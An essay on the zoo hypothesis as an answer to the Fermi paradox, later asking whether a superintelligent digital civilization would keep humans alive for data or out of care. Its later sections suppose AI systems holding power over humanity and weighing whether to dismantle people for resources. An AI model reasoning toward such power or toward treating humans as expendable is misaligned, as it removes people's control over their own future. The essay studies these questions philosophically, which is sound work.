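# The zoo hypothesis and whether a digital civilization would preserve humans

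## The missing aliens and the proposal that they are leaving us alone

The zoo hypothesis is the proposal that humans have found no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth because advanced civilizations know of Earth and deliberately avoid contact with it. The American radio astronomer John Ball named the idea in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), a three-page paper in the planetary science journal *Icarus*. The hypothesis is one of many answers to the Fermi paradox, the tension between reasons to expect many extraterrestrial civilizations and the lack of evidence for any.

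*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) sets out what the hypothesis requires. One or more civilizations must know that humans exist, be able to reach us, and have decided neither to disturb us nor to let us find out about them. This decision is a policy of non-interference, which means not harming, helping or contacting a less advanced society.

### Why the silence needs explaining

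In 1950, at lunch with colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. They had talked about flying saucers earlier, and his colleagues understood at once that he meant aliens. Fermi published nothing on the subject, and the puzzle is much older than he was. In 1686, the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle had a character in one of his dialogues object that if the Moon had inhabitants, they would have come here already.

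Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with first making the paradox explicit, in 1975. The argument is roughly that planets are common, the universe is very large and very old, and the laws of physics and chemistry, which allowed life to begin early in Earth's history, are the same everywhere. So life ought to be common, and some of it ought to have developed technology, but as Viewing wrote, "we do not see them."

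On Earth, a technological species took about 4 billion years to appear, which is most of the planet's history so far. Rocky planets in the Galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, while Earth is about 4.5 billion. If life on other planets needed as long as it did here, Crawford reasons, other civilizations should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years on us. This weakens the objection that the process may usually take longer elsewhere or never finish.

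That figure is uncertain. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, used a median age of 6.4 billion years for Earth-like planets, which makes the lead 1.9 billion years, give or take 0.7 billion. The difference between the two estimates matters very little, because crossing the Galaxy would take far less time than either.

The astronomer Michael Hart, in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), imagined a civilization that sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light years. Each colony later sends out ships of its own. If nobody pauses between voyages, the frontier also moves at a tenth of the speed of light, and the settlers cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts before launching its own ships, the time roughly doubles. Later writers have been more cautious,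 and Ćirković gives a range from 1 million to 100 million years. The shorter of the two head starts is still about nineteen times as long as the slowest of these crossings.

Hart used the same arithmetic against the suggestion that aliens haven't had time to get here. He allowed 2 million years for them to reach any given planet, which he considered generous. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 such intervals. If lack of time were the explanation, the first starfaring species would have had to appear only after some 5,000 intervals, and we would have had to become the second within one interval of it. He called this a remarkable coincidence, which seems fair. He also thought the engineering was manageable, estimating that a fusion-powered ship would set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

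Hart wanted to explain why no beings from outer space are on Earth now, an observation he called Fact A. He allowed that some might have visited in the past, as long as none stayed. Fact A is a much firmer starting point than the lack of radio signals because, as Crawford concedes, astronomers are far from having searched the sky thoroughly. There is less room for doubt about Earth itself. Building on Hart and Viewing, Crawford argues that no civilization has taken over the planet for its own purposes in the billions of years that life has existed here, because if one had, humans would not be here with their evolutionary history intact.

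The absence of visitors needs explaining even if civilizations are short-lived. Crawford shows this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form and the share of planets on which life arises. He sets the factors as generously as possible, so that one new civilization appears every year, and supposes that each lasts 1,000 years. Then only about 1,000 exist now, the nearest probably several thousand light years away, and radio astronomers could easily have missed them all. But over the history of the Galaxy, some 10 billion would have existed, about one for every ten stars. Anyone this optimistic about life has to explain why none of them settled here.

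Viewing thought that either intelligent life is much rarer than people believe or Earth lies in "a volume of space that has been artificially preserved in a 'natural' state". Nearly half a century later, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2023), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, reviewed the attempted solutions and reached the same two possibilities. Crawford now leans towards rarity, mainly because he sees no reason to assume that many civilizations would all follow one rule (the "uniformity of motive" assumption). But if civilizations are common, he considers deliberate concealment the most plausible explanation.

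### Ball's argument

Ball accepted most of what people searching for alien signals believed in the early 1970s. According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII*, he agreed that life emerges wherever conditions are right and that there are many such places. He disagreed with his colleagues' belief that aliens want to talk to us.

Ball starts by arguing that few civilizations in the Galaxy should be near our level of development, because technological history is so short compared with the time available. If civilizations began at random moments over 2 billion years, for example, only about one in 100,000 would have begun within 10,000 years of ours, before or after. The rest would be far behind us or far ahead, and those ahead might be where Earth will be, in his words, "a few million years hence".

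*The Laboratory Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes Ball's view, based on an analogy with civilizations on Earth, that most civilizations that lag behind would eventually be "engulfed and destroyed, tamed, or perhaps assimilated". Only the most advanced civilizations therefore need considering, since they would be "in some sense, in control of the universe", and whatever happens to Earth would happen because they want it or permit it.

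Ball observed that humans already set aside wilderness areas where nature can develop without them. Felton adds the example of isolated peoples whom governments deliberately leave alone. If humans can do this, a far more powerful species could do it better and on a larger scale. In the perfect zoo or sanctuary, Ball wrote, the animals "do not interact with, and are unaware of, their zookeepers". From inside, such a place would look just like an empty galaxy, which is how Ball explains the silence. He predicts that we will never find the keepers, because they do not want to be found and have the technology to stay hidden. Ball admitted that observation could therefore refute the hypothesis but never confirm it. He also called it "pessimistic and psychologically unpleasant", and said it would be nicer to believe that the aliens want to talk to us.

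The weak point in Ball's argument is its use of human history, from which he draws opposite lessons. He relies on conquest and absorption to show that the most advanced civilizations end up in control, and on nature reserves to show that those in control would spare us. Both patterns are real, but reserves on Earth have mostly come after conquest and occupy what was left over. The analogy therefore supports only the claim that the powerful sometimes hold back, and Ball needs something closer to "usually", at least where Earth is concerned.

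In *Why SETI Will Fail*, Zuckerman (2019) argues that aliens who came here would not have hidden. Nobody could detect life on Earth even from the nearest stars, he says, so the aliens would have had to visit before they could consider making it a zoo. They would most likely have arrived long before humans existed, and they would have had no reason to hide from dinosaurs, trees and fish. By the time a technological species evolved, they would have been living openly all over the solar system.

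The objection has some force against a zoo that exists for the sake of humans, but it rests on two doubtful premises. The first is that aliens would have to travel here to learn that Earth had life. Human astronomers are planning telescopes that will look for signs of life in the atmospheres of distant planets, as Crawford describes, so an older civilization would hardly need to visit. The second is that aliens would protect only worlds with minds on them. Keepers who valued any living world would have stayed away from the start. Their rule would have to be broader than Ball's picture of a zoo suggests. It would cover biospheres, and humans would be protected only because they evolved in one.

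Twelve years later, Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, listed ten possible answers to Fermi's question, ranging from the absence of any other civilization to the existence of a supernatural god. Two answers in the middle are versions of the zoo hypothesis. In one, a few alien scientists are studying us discreetly, and in the other, their civilization as a whole is studying us in some detail. The answer just before these is that the aliens know about us and don't care: "We pose no threat, and we have nothing they want." Ball considered this answer likely, but thought it was unpopular because it hurts human pride.

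From Earth, indifference and a policy of non-interference would look the same. But beings who leave Earth alone because they have no use for it will stop if they find one, whereas beings who follow a policy have a reason to continue. Ball made a similar point when he gave two explanations, neither involving kindness, for why someone able to squash us like a bug would not have done so: either we are worth more to him alive, or we do little harm to whatever he is doing.

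### Earlier versions

Ball was not the first to think of it. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky believed that the universe was full of life. In a late essay, *Planets Are Inhabited by Living Creatures*, Tsiolkovsky (1933) responded to critics who said that other reasonable beings, if they existed, would have visited Earth. He answered that perhaps they will visit us yet.

His fuller answer is very close to Ball's. *Tsiolkovsky, Russian Cosmism and Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Lytkin et al., 1995) reports that Tsiolkovsky thought advanced beings could have come long ago and raised humans to their own level, but refrained in the hope that we might develop something of our own to add to galactic civilization. *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence* (Finney, Lytkin and Finney, 2000) quotes his description of what they were waiting for, "a new and wonderful stream of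 life". His philosophical writings remained almost unknown for most of the twentieth century, so Ball probably reached the idea on his own.

Parts of the zoo hypothesis also appeared in fiction. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, cites the opening of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, in which Martians study humanity as a man with a microscope studies creatures in a drop of water. They are only a partial precedent, since they watch in order to invade. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) names Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) as possibly the first suggestion that intelligent races might observe younger civilizations without interfering. By the time Ball published, television viewers knew the principle from *Star Trek*, whose Prime Directive forbids starship crews to interfere with the development of less advanced societies.

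### Variants

Several related hypotheses share the zoo hypothesis's central claim but differ over what the aliens are doing. In the laboratory hypothesis, which Ball himself proposed and called "morbid and grotesque", the aliens keep silent because humans are the subjects of an experiment. He placed it outside science because, if someone is tampering with our world, we can no longer trust the observations from which the argument began.

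In 1987, the British writer Martyn Fogg proposed the interdict hypothesis. It holds that civilizations spread through the Galaxy long before humans existed, settled into a stable order and agreed to put life-bearing planets off limits, mainly because of what they could learn from such planets. The agreement makes this version more political than Ball's and similar to the Galactic Club, a supposed association of civilizations that agrees on rules of contact and enforces them.

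Crawford uses the term "nursery hypothesis" for the version that the physicist and novelist David Brin favoured in a 1983 review. In this version, the isolation eventually ends. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) describes two forms of it: the observers may be waiting until humans are mature enough to join a galactic network, or they may leave young planets undisturbed while the species there grow up.

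In 2001, Stephen Baxter, another science fiction writer, proposed the planetarium hypothesis, in which aliens surround humanity with an artificial sky that shows an empty universe. The idea is hard to use as a solution to the Fermi paradox because the ages of the planets, which create the paradox, would also be part of the illusion.

### The same question about digital minds

None of Ball's steps requires the keepers to be living creatures. Crawford avoids the phrase "extraterrestrial life" because non-biological entities might exist, and might even outnumber the biological species that gave rise to them. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) suggests that an alien artificial intelligence might leave us alone as an unintended side effect of making the best use of its resources. It might also do so on purpose, because an artificial intelligence that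 humans developed independently could contain algorithms different enough from its own to be worth having.

A similar imbalance of power could arise on Earth without aliens. Suppose that people build a superintelligence, an artificial mind or group of minds far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and that such minds multiply and begin to run their own affairs. They would then form a digital civilization, a society of minds that run on computers and together hold more power than humanity. Our future would depend on its decisions, much as Ball thought it already depends on those of the oldest civilizations in the Galaxy. A digital civilization that chose restraint might keep a human reserve, meaning territory and resources left to biological humans.

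The two cases differ in ways that affect how much we can learn about one from the other. Ball's aliens come from elsewhere and have a galaxy to spread into, whereas a digital civilization would start out on the planet it would have to spare. The people in a human reserve would also know who their keepers were, because humans had built them or their ancestors, so the secrecy that Ball's hypothesis requires would not apply. Ball inferred restraint from the observation that nobody has taken over Earth. No comparable observation exists for digital minds, because no digital civilization has yet had the chance to take anything over. Any case for expecting restraint from one therefore has to rest on whether a powerful civilization would have good reasons to hold back and would keep acting on them.

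## Restraint for the sake of knowledge

A powerful civilization might hold back because it wants to learn something that interfering would spoil. A civilization that can cross the Galaxy presumably has plenty of energy and raw material, and worked out physics and chemistry long ago. But it could not work out from physics whether most intelligent species invent money, believe in gods or destroy themselves in wars. These things depend on history, so it would need to study species whose histories ran separately from its own.

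The histories have to be separate because civilizations that resemble each other provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the observers want to know how common some habit is among *n* civilizations, and any two of these civilizations resemble each other in this respect with a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The *n* civilizations then provide only as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand civilizations provide as much evidence as about ten independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above ten. Observers who made a thousand young worlds even this slightly alike by broadcasting their encyclopedia to them would lose about 99 percent of the evidence those worlds could have provided.

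Contact is also irreversible, whereas observers who wait can still make contact later. An old civilization loses little by waiting. In Nielsen's thought experiment, the observers' civilization is a million years old, so the 10,000 years of human civilization are only 1 percent of its history. *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe*, a paper by the radio astronomer Thomas Kuiper, puts the shortest meaningful interval for a community spanning the Galaxy at about 100,000 years, or ten times the length of human civilization, because a signal from the centre of the Galaxy takes some 30,000 years to reach Earth.

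### Kuiper and Morris, Fogg and Ball

Kuiper and another astronomer, Mark Morris, had already argued for leaving young cultures alone. Their paper *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1977) started from much the same arithmetic as Hart's. If fusion ships can travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the Galaxy is either almost empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized. If it is colonized, somebody has left Earth alone. They argued that all we have to offer such a civilization is an independent culture, which early contact would overwhelm.

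The argument has three premises: starfarers don't need our metals or water, which they can get more easily elsewhere; our culture may produce something theirs has not; and a young culture that meets a far older one will copy instead of inventing. If so, the observers may watch us in secret for as long as they like, or they may end the quarantine once our culture can survive the meeting. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, observe that beings who kept Earth as a preserve could make contact at any time. Kuiper thought they might use a radio beacon, because it would disturb us least. Until then they would let us suffer our plagues and wars, because rescuing us would also be contact.

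Kuiper and Morris were not fully committed to this picture. Kuiper recalls in the later paper that they also suggested aliens may be ignoring us rather than avoiding us, because they have no reason to get in touch. He compares humanity to an isolated Amazonian tribe that learns of industrial society. The tribe would have to trek through the jungle to the nearest outpost, and might get an indifferent reception. The two suggestions are hard to combine, because if our independent culture is valuable enough to protect, some of the aliens should be looking forward to our sharing it.

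Fogg's interdict hypothesis explains why knowledge might matter more than territory. He imagined a full and settled galaxy where nobody can grow much by expanding, so only information is still worth acquiring. Planets with life keep producing new information as their history continues, so the settlers' agreement to leave them alone has no natural end. The settlers may still observe these planets and take samples.

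Fogg's version assumes that the information is worth more to the settlers than the planet, which is doubtful. Information is easy to copy, so all the settlers would share the benefit of leaving Earth alone, while any settler that seized Earth would have it to itself. Each settler would therefore do best if it alone broke the agreement. This makes Fogg's version more dependent on enforcement than Kuiper and Morris's.

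Fogg's settlers would value even a planet of microbes, which helps answer the objection in *Why SETI Will Fail* that aliens would have arrived before there was anyone to hide from. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) restates the objection, arguing that any nearby civilization would have learned from space telescopes that Earth was noteworthy long before humans appeared, and would have had ages to send probes and study life here in ways that are impossible from a distance. The objection is serious because it relies on the same curiosity that Kuiper, Morris and Fogg ascribe to aliens. A research station on the Moon would not have disturbed life on Earth, so the aliens would have had no obvious reason to hide it.

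The best answer is that observers who had seen intelligence evolve elsewhere would expect that some descendant of fish might one day build a telescope and find the station or its ruins. They would have to hide their equipment from the start or be sure of removing it in time. That is possible, but they would have to plan the quarantine for billions of years, and good fieldwork habits alone would not be enough.

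Ball's laboratory hypothesis assumes the same curiosity but not the restraint. It adds the premise that the keepers can learn more by interfering than by watching, which is true of most human science. Such keepers could send us a famine or a prophet to study how we respond. Felton quotes Ball's complaint that the idea "makes no predictions", and it is indeed useless as an explanation of the silence. It does show that, although a wish to learn about humans is a reason to keep some in existence, whether they live in a sanctuary or a laboratory depends on what the keepers want to know.

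### Smart's argument against sending messages

The American futurist John Smart gives a different reason for silence. His paper *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that advancing civilizations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computing systems instead of spreading outwards, and end up in something like a black hole. There, he suggests, the civilizations of the universe eventually merge. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) writes that each would bring unique but finite and incomplete science, experience and wisdom to the merger. They would compare these and perhaps build something more complex together.

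If all civilizations are heading for a merger, messages between them do harm. The distances between civilizations are so great, and the time before each one transcends is so short, that they can hardly hold a conversation and can send only one-way messages or probes. The civilizations that receive these will become more alike and have less to teach one another when they merge. Smart concludes that advanced civilizations might adopt an ethical rule against such messages, and he identifies this rule with the zoo hypothesis. The rule is stricter than anything in Kuiper and Morris, since it would forbid even a gift of useful knowledge. It would still allow civilizations to look and listen from a distance, and it would end at the merger.

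Most of this is very speculative. Smart writes that there is little science to prove or disprove his belief that life everywhere becomes postbiological and grows more ethical as it does. But his hypothesis, unlike Ball's, makes predictions that astronomers could check. A civilization's stray radio and television signals should stop once it enters its postbiological phase, apart from a few brief broadcasts by immature societies. Planets with signs of life should be rarer in the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable zone, where civilizations have had longer to transcend and disappear.

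The argument about diversity doesn't depend on the black holes. It requires only that civilizations will one day pool their knowledge, and the formula above shows what they would lose by becoming alike. But messages may not always reduce variety. People who receive a foreign idea often combine it with their own and produce something that neither culture would have reached alone. A message could therefore lead to more new ideas in total, even though the two civilizations could no longer serve as independent checks on each other. Observers should keep silent if they want independent evidence, but they might do better to send a message and wait for a reply if they want new ideas.

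### Humans as data for a superintelligence

De Visscher's suggestion that an alien artificial intelligence might spare us for the sake of unfamiliar algorithms is Kuiper and Morris's argument with a machine as the observer. Other writers have applied the same reasoning to machines that humans build. *AI Needs Us?*, an online essay, assumes that a superintelligence would have solved most of its practical problems and that its main remaining incentive would be to learn. It then argues that the superintelligence could not learn everything about humans without preserving some of them.

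The essay starts from the point that any model of humanity leaves something out, as a map does of its territory. It then turns to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. If no program much shorter than a full record of a human life could reproduce that life, a superintelligence could not compress us without losing something. Human society may also be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run step by step. The essay illustrates the difficulty of prediction with billiards. Predicting a ball's ninth collision requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and by the fifty-sixth, according to a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, the prediction must include every elementary particle in the universe. Human history is much more complicated than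 billiards, so a superintelligence that wanted to understand it would have to watch it unfold.

These arguments make a decent case that humans are hard to predict, but not that a superintelligence would devote resources to observing them. One reader of the essay replied that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so by the same reasoning the superintelligence should take humans apart and use their atoms to calculate pi. The essay's author answered that a superintelligence would rather study complex things than simple ones. But random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, and a cloud of hot gas has more than a city of the same mass, so unpredictability is easy to find without humans.

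The argument needs a measure on which humans score well and noise does not. Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced, is a better candidate. It is roughly the amount of computation needed to produce a thing from its shortest description. Noise is shallow because its shortest description is a copy of it. Living things are deep because they are the product of billions of years of evolution, so a superintelligence that valued depth would at least prefer humans to random matter such as gas.

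A superintelligence might still prefer its own creations. Another reader argued that things which merely happen to exist are seldom the best of their kind for any purpose. Nobody designed humanity to be interesting, so in that reader's view a superintelligence that wanted interesting things could make better ones, and would regard us much as we regard rocks. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the same argument about diversity. A superintelligence that wanted a range of perspectives could design many artificial minds that differed from one another far more than humans do and used much less energy.

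The reply to both is that nobody can design an observer whose judgment is independent of their own. If a superintelligence is mistaken about how minds work, every mind it builds may share the mistake, however varied those minds look. Minds it did not build, such as ours, could expose the mistake. This seems to be the strongest reason for a machine to preserve us, and it is the same reason aliens leave us alone in the zoo hypothesis.

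This argument is weaker for a digital civilization, which would not be independent of humans in the way that aliens are. Today's language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, and a digital civilization that grew out of such systems would have absorbed our culture before it had one of its own. It would influence humans too, since people in a reserve would know that far more capable minds existed and would probably have relied on them for years. The independent culture that Kuiper and Morris thought worth protecting would be largely gone by the time a digital civilization could protect it.

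A digital civilization would still have some things to learn from humans. Our bodies and brains evolved without any help from machines, and our future choices are not on record. A third reader of the essay gave a more practical reason for interest in us, one that doesn't assume any love of learning. A superintelligence may expect to meet others in space, and it would want to predict how they behave and what the species that built them were like. Humans would be its only specimen of a species that builds a superintelligence. But a civilization would have limited resources for making these predictions, and it would look for the method that uses the fewest.

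### Cheaper ways to learn the same things

A digital civilization could learn about humans most easily from existing records, such as our books, films, genomes and medical files, and it could add detailed brain scans. These may be enough to answer questions about what humans have been like. They would not answer a question that nobody had thought to ask while there were still people to examine, which gives some reason to keep living humans.

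Simulation is the more serious rival, because a simulation can teach its maker something new. Chess programs became far stronger than any human by playing against themselves, and they learned a great deal that their programmers did not know. This worked because the rules of chess are completely known. Nobody knows the rules of a human society that completely, so a simulated society can be wrong in ways that only observing real people would reveal. The reader who mentioned other superintelligences accepted this but concluded that the machine would need some humans to calibrate its simulations and would no longer need them once the simulations worked.

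*AI Needs Us?* gives two answers. The first is that calibration never ends, since a small invention or cultural shift can make a working model inaccurate. This is plausible for a model of humanity's whole future, but much less so for one that only has to be good enough for some purpose. The second comes from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which superintelligent machines sometimes have to model a society's members in such detail to get useful answers that the simulated people are alive, and switching off the simulation is genocide. This would deter only a machine that already objected to killing people, and such a machine would have a reason to spare us whether or not it wanted our data.

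How much energy it would take to simulate humans is less clear than either side suggests. The claim about energy on Yudkowsky and Soares's website concerns minds that a superintelligence designs from scratch, which could well use less energy than people. But nobody knows whether a computer could reproduce everything a human brain does on less than the roughly 100 watts a living person uses. If it could not, observing a living person would be the most energy-efficient way to find out what a human will do next, though this comparison leaves out the farmland needed to feed that person.

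Even then, the keepers might not want many of us. Suppose they are interested in averages, and any two people are correlated at 0.01. By the same formula as before, 10,000 people provide as much information as 99 independent ones, and 8 billion provide as much as 100. The other 7.99999 billion add only about 1 percent. A large population is more useful for studying rare traits. If one person in a million does something remarkable, a population of 8 billion contains about 8,000 such people, while a village of 10,000 would produce one every hundred generations on average. *AI Needs Us?* is therefore right to emphasize outliers, which could make a large population worth keeping.

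A large population may still be only one example of a civilization. Keepers who wanted to study how societies develop would learn more from a thousand isolated groups than from one connected world, and they would have to prevent the groups from meeting. One of the essay's readers imagined a similar arrangement, in which real people live on thousands of planets under skies that are false beyond a certain distance. The researcher's interests differ from ours here, because watching a free population shows what happened, but to find out why, a scientist changes one thing and holds the rest steady. Interference does contaminate the data, as training a language model on other models' output does, but a careful experimenter can handle that by leaving a small control group alone.

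If Anyone Builds It states the general objection: "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." Some of its evidence doesn't address the argument about data. For example, it reports that a human and a chess program together play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who work with an AI often do worse than the AI without them. These are reasons not to employ humans as colleagues, but the argument about data treats them as something to study, which doesn't require them to be helpful. The objection still applies, because a superintelligence looking for the best source of information would preserve living humans for that purpose only if it found nothing better.

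### What the information would have to be like

Free humans would be the best source of information only if that information did not exist yet, like the laws, religions and mathematics people will produce over the next ten thousand years. A digital civilization can store anything already in our bodies, buildings and archives, and then it no longer needs us as a source.

The information would also have to be the kind that disappears under control. Captivity makes it easier to measure how long humans live on a given diet, but impossible to observe the institutions they set up when nobody is steering them. So the keepers would have to be curious about freedom itself, or about things that only free people produce. They would also have to care about rarities, since otherwise preserving a single village would be enough. And they would have to distrust their simulations on these points, even after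 centuries of checking them against real human societies.

Finally, the keepers' interest in studying humans would have to last, and to keep outweighing the value of whatever else they could do with the land and sunlight that humans use. Most research reaches a point where another year of data adds little, and keepers with a million years of human history on record might reasonably conclude that they had reached it.

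A superintelligence that simply wanted knowledge would not necessarily meet these conditions, which describe a narrow and rather refined interest. The conditions are not absurd, since historians and anthropologists have interests of roughly this kind, and a digital civilization might too, although its motives could be quite unlike ours. But even then, that interest would give it no reason to care about the welfare of the people in the reserve. If a famine broke out there, it might study how they coped instead of helping them.

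## Restraint for the sake of those left alone

Keepers who cared about the people they watched would have other reasons for holding back, three of which writers on contact often treat as one. First, contact may harm the weaker society. Second, it may take away that society's control over its own future, even if it does no other damage. Third, a civilization that develops on its own may have a value that contact would destroy, whether or not anybody is studying it.

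These reasons support different rules. Suppose the observers could send a young civilization a vaccine recipe that would do no harm and that people would be glad to have. Observers who worry only about harm could send it, and so could those who respect self-determination, as long as people were free to refuse it. Observers who value independent development for its own sake would have to withhold it.

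### The Prime Directive, the serum and the nursery

*Star Trek*'s Prime Directive is the popular statement of non-interference. *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid* (Dvorsky, 2007) explains that the rule covers every society that has not yet built a faster-than-light engine. Starship crews may not tell such a society about aliens or advanced technology, and they may not change its natural course, even with good intentions and in complete secrecy. *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine* (Varoufakis, 2021) quotes Captain Kirk's view that a captain must sacrifice his own life, and his crew's, rather than break the rule. Captain Picard defends the rule by pointing to the harm interference causes, saying that whenever mankind has interfered, however good its intentions, "the results are invariably disastrous."

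Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, reads the rule as a deliberate criticism of American foreign policy during the Vietnam War. He mentions the episode "Patterns of Force" (1968), in which a historian tries to bring order to a chaotic planet by copying the efficiency of Nazi Germany without the cruelty. The society turns cruel anyway, and its people set out to exterminate their neighbours.

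Picard's "invariably" is too strong. In 1803, a Spanish expedition set out to carry smallpox vaccine to the American colonies and the Philippines, and few people would call the result a disaster (although the Spanish had also brought smallpox to the Americas). Many of the worst contacts in human history involved new diseases and people who wanted land, but a radio message carries no germs. The argument from harm also gets weaker as the observers gain experience, since a civilization that has watched many first contacts might know how to manage one.

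*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives an example that separates self-determination from harm. Two parents hope that their child will one day take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it will choose to, and the child might be perfectly happy as a farmer. The parents might still hope for this outcome but decline to use the serum because the injection would be overbearing or show too little respect for the child's autonomy. Bostrom compares them to a God who could intervene anywhere but sometimes holds back to leave room for human free will.

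The example supports a narrower rule than the Prime Directive. Parents who decline the serum can still tell the child what they hope for, teach it to drive a tractor, and take it to hospital when it breaks a leg. The serum is objectionable because it settles the choice without involving the child's judgment. Telling a young civilization that it has neighbours would not directly bypass its judgment in this way. The best reply is that knowledge of a far older civilization might have much the same effect. If people learned that their elders had all given up religion, for example, they would find it hard to keep treating religion as an open question.

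Political philosophers have applied the same principle to nations. John Stuart Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), argued that outsiders should not usually free a people from its own tyrant, because a people that has not won its liberty for itself is unlikely to keep it. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), developed Mill's argument but made exceptions for enslavement and massacre, since a people being slaughtered by its government is not governing itself. Mill applied the rule only between nations he considered civilized, which excluded the kind of society a zoo would exist to protect, and he defended British rule in India on that basis.

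David Brin's nursery version relies more on the value of independent development. Science Frontiers, a newsletter about scientific anomalies, reprints the passage from his 1983 review, *The "Great Silence"*. Brin's argument requires only one older species to have been wiser than humans and to have lasted long enough to teach later spacefarers to respect "the hidden potential of life". The silence would then be like that of a nursery, where adults speak softly to avoid disturbing the infant's "extravagant and colourful time of dreaming."

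Kuiper and Morris also wanted to protect young cultures, but for the sake of what older ones could learn from them. In Brin's nursery, a young culture's dreams matter even if nobody else ever hears about them. This kind of value is easier to accept in light of a case the philosopher Richard Routley described in 1973, in which the last person alive sets about destroying every remaining plant and animal. Most people feel that he does something wrong, although he leaves no other person worse off. If a forest can matter in this way, perhaps a civilization can too. But people, unlike forests, may not want to be left alone, and a civilization's independence is not always good for them. An infant in a nursery is kept warm and fed, but most Europeans had no such security in 1348, when the Black Death arrived.

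### The duty to aid

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, before vaccinators stopped the last natural outbreak in 1977. Anyone able to cross interstellar space could presumably have ended it sooner, with little effort and without being seen, so if kindly observers were here, they watched the deaths and did not intervene.

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) explains why the hidden observers' restraint looks so bad. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer argues that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, however far away it is. The hidden observers would be able to prevent a great many such deaths with even less sacrifice.

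The fictional rule is hard to defend against this objection because, as Dvorsky notes, it prohibits even secret help. Secret help involves no contact, so the harm done by contact cannot justify prohibiting it. Decker (2015), in *Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly?*, reports that the ethics and science writer Janet Stemwedel weighed the rule's consequences and its effects on autonomy, and found it valuable only if its enforcers allow exceptions.

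The clearest exception is extinction. In the 1994 episode "Homeward", a planet is losing its atmosphere, and Picard decides that he must let its people die. None of the three arguments supports his decision, because death would end the people's self-determination and their independent development, and contact could hardly harm them more. Nielsen imagines that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended in nuclear war, and that an alien comes to find out why Earth's broadcasts have stopped. The alien finds craters where the great cities stood, and evidence that humans had sent a few people into orbit not long before. If the alien had instead been here all along and could have disabled the missiles, every reason for letting humans develop in their own way would have been a reason to disable them.

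Restraint is harder to justify in the case of plagues and massacres, because the society survives and goes on developing while the loss falls on the individuals who die. Theologians have struggled with this problem of evil for centuries, and some of their answers could also apply to the observers. Free will might explain why God permits massacres, but it is a poor explanation for smallpox. Believers can add that God may compensate the victims after death. Bostrom mentions a similar possibility for people in a computer simulation, since the simulators might be able to continue their lives after they die. Ordinary aliens who keep no copies of the dead cannot compensate them, so they need a stronger justification than God does for not intervening.

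### Possible excuses

The observers might fear that people who expect rescue will stop looking after themselves. This makes sense when people know who is rescuing them, but they cannot rely on help they do not know about. Secret help could still hold them back. Humans learned about vaccines and clean water largely because of epidemics, and people secretly shielded from disease would be helpless if the shield failed. That is a reason to leave a civilization some problems to solve, but it does not excuse the smallpox deaths after 1900, because there was little left to learn from them a century after Edward Jenner introduced vaccination.

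Smallpox patients had not consented to help from aliens, either, but observers could have assumed that they wanted to live, as doctors do when they treat unconscious strangers. Many of the patients were praying for help. Consent matters more when people disagree about what would count as help. Humans have never agreed on which religion is true or how a country should be governed, and secretly settling such questions for them would be like injecting the whole species with Bostrom's serum. Stopping a massacre overrides the will of the killers, but the victims would consent, and Walzer sensibly puts them first in his exception.

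Perhaps the observers do help, but too discreetly for us to notice. Humans have helped foxes this way. In 1978, Swiss researchers began leaving out chicken heads containing rabies vaccine, and similar programmes later eliminated the disease from foxes across most of western Europe without the foxes knowing. We would not know either if somebody had diverted an asteroid or suppressed a virus worse than smallpox. This possibility fits all the evidence only because it predicts nothing. Discreet helpers would have let smallpox and the Holocaust happen, so they must intervene only in far larger disasters, and it is hard to see why kind observers would set their threshold so high.

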